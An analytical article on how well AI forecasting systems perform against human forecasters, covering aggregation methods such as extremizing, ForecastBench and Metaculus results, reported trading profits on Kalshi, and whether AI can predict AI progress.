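In Metaculus's tests of AI forecasting programs, or bots, small teams of leading bots have done better than single bots or large teams. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored 4.51 points per question below professional forecasters. Teams of two to ten leading bots were only about 2 points behind the professionals, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse than the small teams. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the same pattern for the next season, when the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals and a team of all 274 was 12.08 points behind.

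The fourth method, extremizing, pushes the combined probability away from 50%. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds a different piece of evidence that favours an event by 7 to 3. Each forecasts 70%, so their average is also 70%. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the ratios, get odds of 49 to 9, and forecast 84%. Dana and colleagues' formula makes exactly this adjustment. If the two people had instead read the same article, 70% would be correct.

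Extremizing therefore tends to work best in groups whose members know different things, such as a chip engineer, an economist and a lawyer. It is riskier with 50 AI researchers who have read the same papers. It also makes a shared mistake worse. The formula would have lowered the 2022 experts' probability of Olympiad gold from 8.6% to 0.9% and worsened their Brier score from 0.84 to 0.98.

None of the four methods removes an error that every source shares. A mean, a median or a weighted average lies between the lowest and the highest forecast, so if every forecast is too low, the result will be too low. Extremizing can produce a result outside that range, but it moves the forecast away from 50%, which isn't necessarily towards the truth. Someone could add a correction for past underestimates of AI, but she would be assuming that people will keep making the same mistake.

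### AI systems that read all the sources

Most AI forecasting systems consist of a commercial language model and a program that guides it through the research. The start-up Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. Such a system can read an expert's blog post, a Kalshi price and a table of benchmark scores within minutes. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while FutureSearch's system takes about ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

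This also means that an AI forecast isn't independent of the other sources. Averaging it with a market price that the system has already read counts the price twice. The combination can still be useful. Bridgewater, an investment firm, found that its AIA Forecaster was less accurate than prices on a set of heavily traded markets, but that combining the two beat the prices alone.

Agreement between two AI forecasting systems is weaker evidence than it seems. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two systems how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three forecasts may be right, but the two systems may also have agreed because they read the same articles and used similar models.

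Spiro measured this problem on 568 resolved Metaculus questions with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging all three forecasts would make the typical error only about 8% smaller than one model's. Spiro contrasts this correlation with 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but the comparison may be misleading because some of the correlation comes from defining error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Under that definition, two people who independently answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors. The models were also older and had no news search, and newer systems may differ more from one another.

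If experts, traders and volunteers all begin to consult the same few models, their forecasts could become more alike. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the release of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than expected given that they also moved towards the truth. His test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, so it doesn't rule out some influence.

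### Likely parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap like the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time, compared with 14–16% for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems. This is a weaker finding than equal accuracy, because the data can't show whether the systems and the superforecasters differ.

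Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May. Cassi's system later ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which more often require judgement about unusual events. It was the first AI system to do so.

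Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update them, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but the institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The comparison also depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, because the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. Dominus counts 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters and up to 3,076 for the AI systems, with no overlap. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

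Good Judgment also complains that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. Its most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the market prices that ForecastBench gives them. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices.

Judging by Dominus's figures, this objection seems to apply to most of the systems but not to the best one. On ForecastBench's accuracy scale, answering 50% to every question scores 50. The institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, and they would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. Cassi's system scored 76.6, which copying can't explain. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

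It is less certain that Cassi's system is better than the market. Its advantage over the market price looks significant when tested alone (p = 0.004) but isn't significant after the correction for multiple tests mentioned earlier. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi beforehand. But the institute chose Cassi for its high score on the same benchmark, so luck could have influenced that choice too.

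### Metaculus's tests against professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same new questions and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. It compares the professionals' median or average forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it picks by their results on other questions. A negative score means the bots did worse.

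| Season | Bots' score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 |

On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the difference between the teams' log scores. A score of −20 means that where the bots gave the actual outcome a 60% probability, the professionals typically gave it about 73%. With a score of −0.26, the professionals would have given it 60.2%.

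The lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026 has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time by chance. Wilson doesn't conclude that the two sides are equal. The interval implied by the p-value, shown in the table's last row, is wide enough that either side could be better by about 6 points.

The best individual professionals still seem to be ahead of the best individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The ranking exaggerates their lead somewhat because it adds up points over all questions, which penalises bots that skip some. In the spring, one of Preseen's bots averaged about as many points per question as the fifth-ranked professional, but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

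AI did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about 50 questions, open to the public. A bot won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other bots came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot, yet it beat start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

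Luck plays a large part in a contest of this size. Preseen's bot came third in the spring Cup but had fallen to about 40th partway through the summer one. The people who enter are also not necessarily the best human forecasters. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and would benefit from a more flattering view, calls the bots' Cup successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

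### What the trading profits show

If AI systems can forecast better than ordinary traders, they should be able to make money trading against them. A developer at Preseen told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The Hindustan Times gives the figure as $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. It also reports that FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a Kalshi portfolio of $100,000. FutureSearch told Alexander that it was also beating the stock market by 25%.

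Neither article cites an audit of any of these profits. The $1.94 million figure is the best supported, because a place in Kalshi's ranking suggests the number comes from the exchange's own records. Alexander believes the founders but presents no financial records.

FutureSearch's gain of about $6,000 on Kalshi could easily be luck. The larger profit is harder to attribute to luck, because if every price on Kalshi had been fair, no betting strategy could have had more than about a 1 in 55,000 chance (35/1,940,000) of turning $35 into $1.94 million. But if a million traders had each tried such a strategy, up to 18 would have succeeded on average, and the public hears mostly about the winners.

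If the profit did come from skill, many of Kalshi's prices must have been noticeably wrong. An AI can profit from such errors without being better than the best human forecasters, if it is better than the people on the other side of its trades and checks hundreds of markets a week, many of them too small to be worth a person's time. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the result, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

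That competition should make prices more accurate, since a market gives traders more weight as they become richer. It will also make prices less useful as a second opinion on an AI system's forecast, because they will increasingly reflect the forecasts of similar systems. Neither article breaks the profits down by subject, so it is unclear whether contracts about AI have benefited.

### Can AI forecast AI?

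None of these contests has shown that AI systems are accurate on questions about AI. Artificial intelligence was one of 17 subjects in Metaculus's spring test, with questions such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March. But Metaculus published separate scores only by question type, such as yes-or-no or numerical, and not by subject. ForecastBench's data questions come from Wikipedia and from sources on armed conflict, economics and share prices, so they provide little evidence about skill at predicting AI progress.

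The few known results are discouraging. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Metaculus users also underestimated AI when they gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Metaculus Cup.

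Some specialists told Alexander that these failures may amount to one large miss, and that forecasters may do better in future. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from how often similar things have happened and then adjusting slightly, doesn't work for AI. An AI system that has learned this method from good human forecasters would make the same mistake. Telling it to assume rapid progress doesn't seem to help, because researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that it then raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what rapid progress would imply for each.

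AI systems have had some success with a narrower task. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether they could tell which of two research ideas would work better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models did no better than guessing. But on 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, a specially trained model chose correctly 29 times (64.4%), compared with 22 times (48.9%) for groups of five human experts, a difference that could be due to chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small models with such training matched or beat leading models without it. This skill could help a laboratory choose its next experiment, but it doesn't involve predicting how fast the field will advance.

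AI systems have started to make forecasts about AI, though the outcomes of most aren't known yet. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked several models to predict future scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions. GPT-5.4 was the most optimistic, predicting that the best score without tools would rise from 56.8% to 74% by October 2027. Even that could be too low, because other forecasters have often underestimated scores on AI benchmarks.
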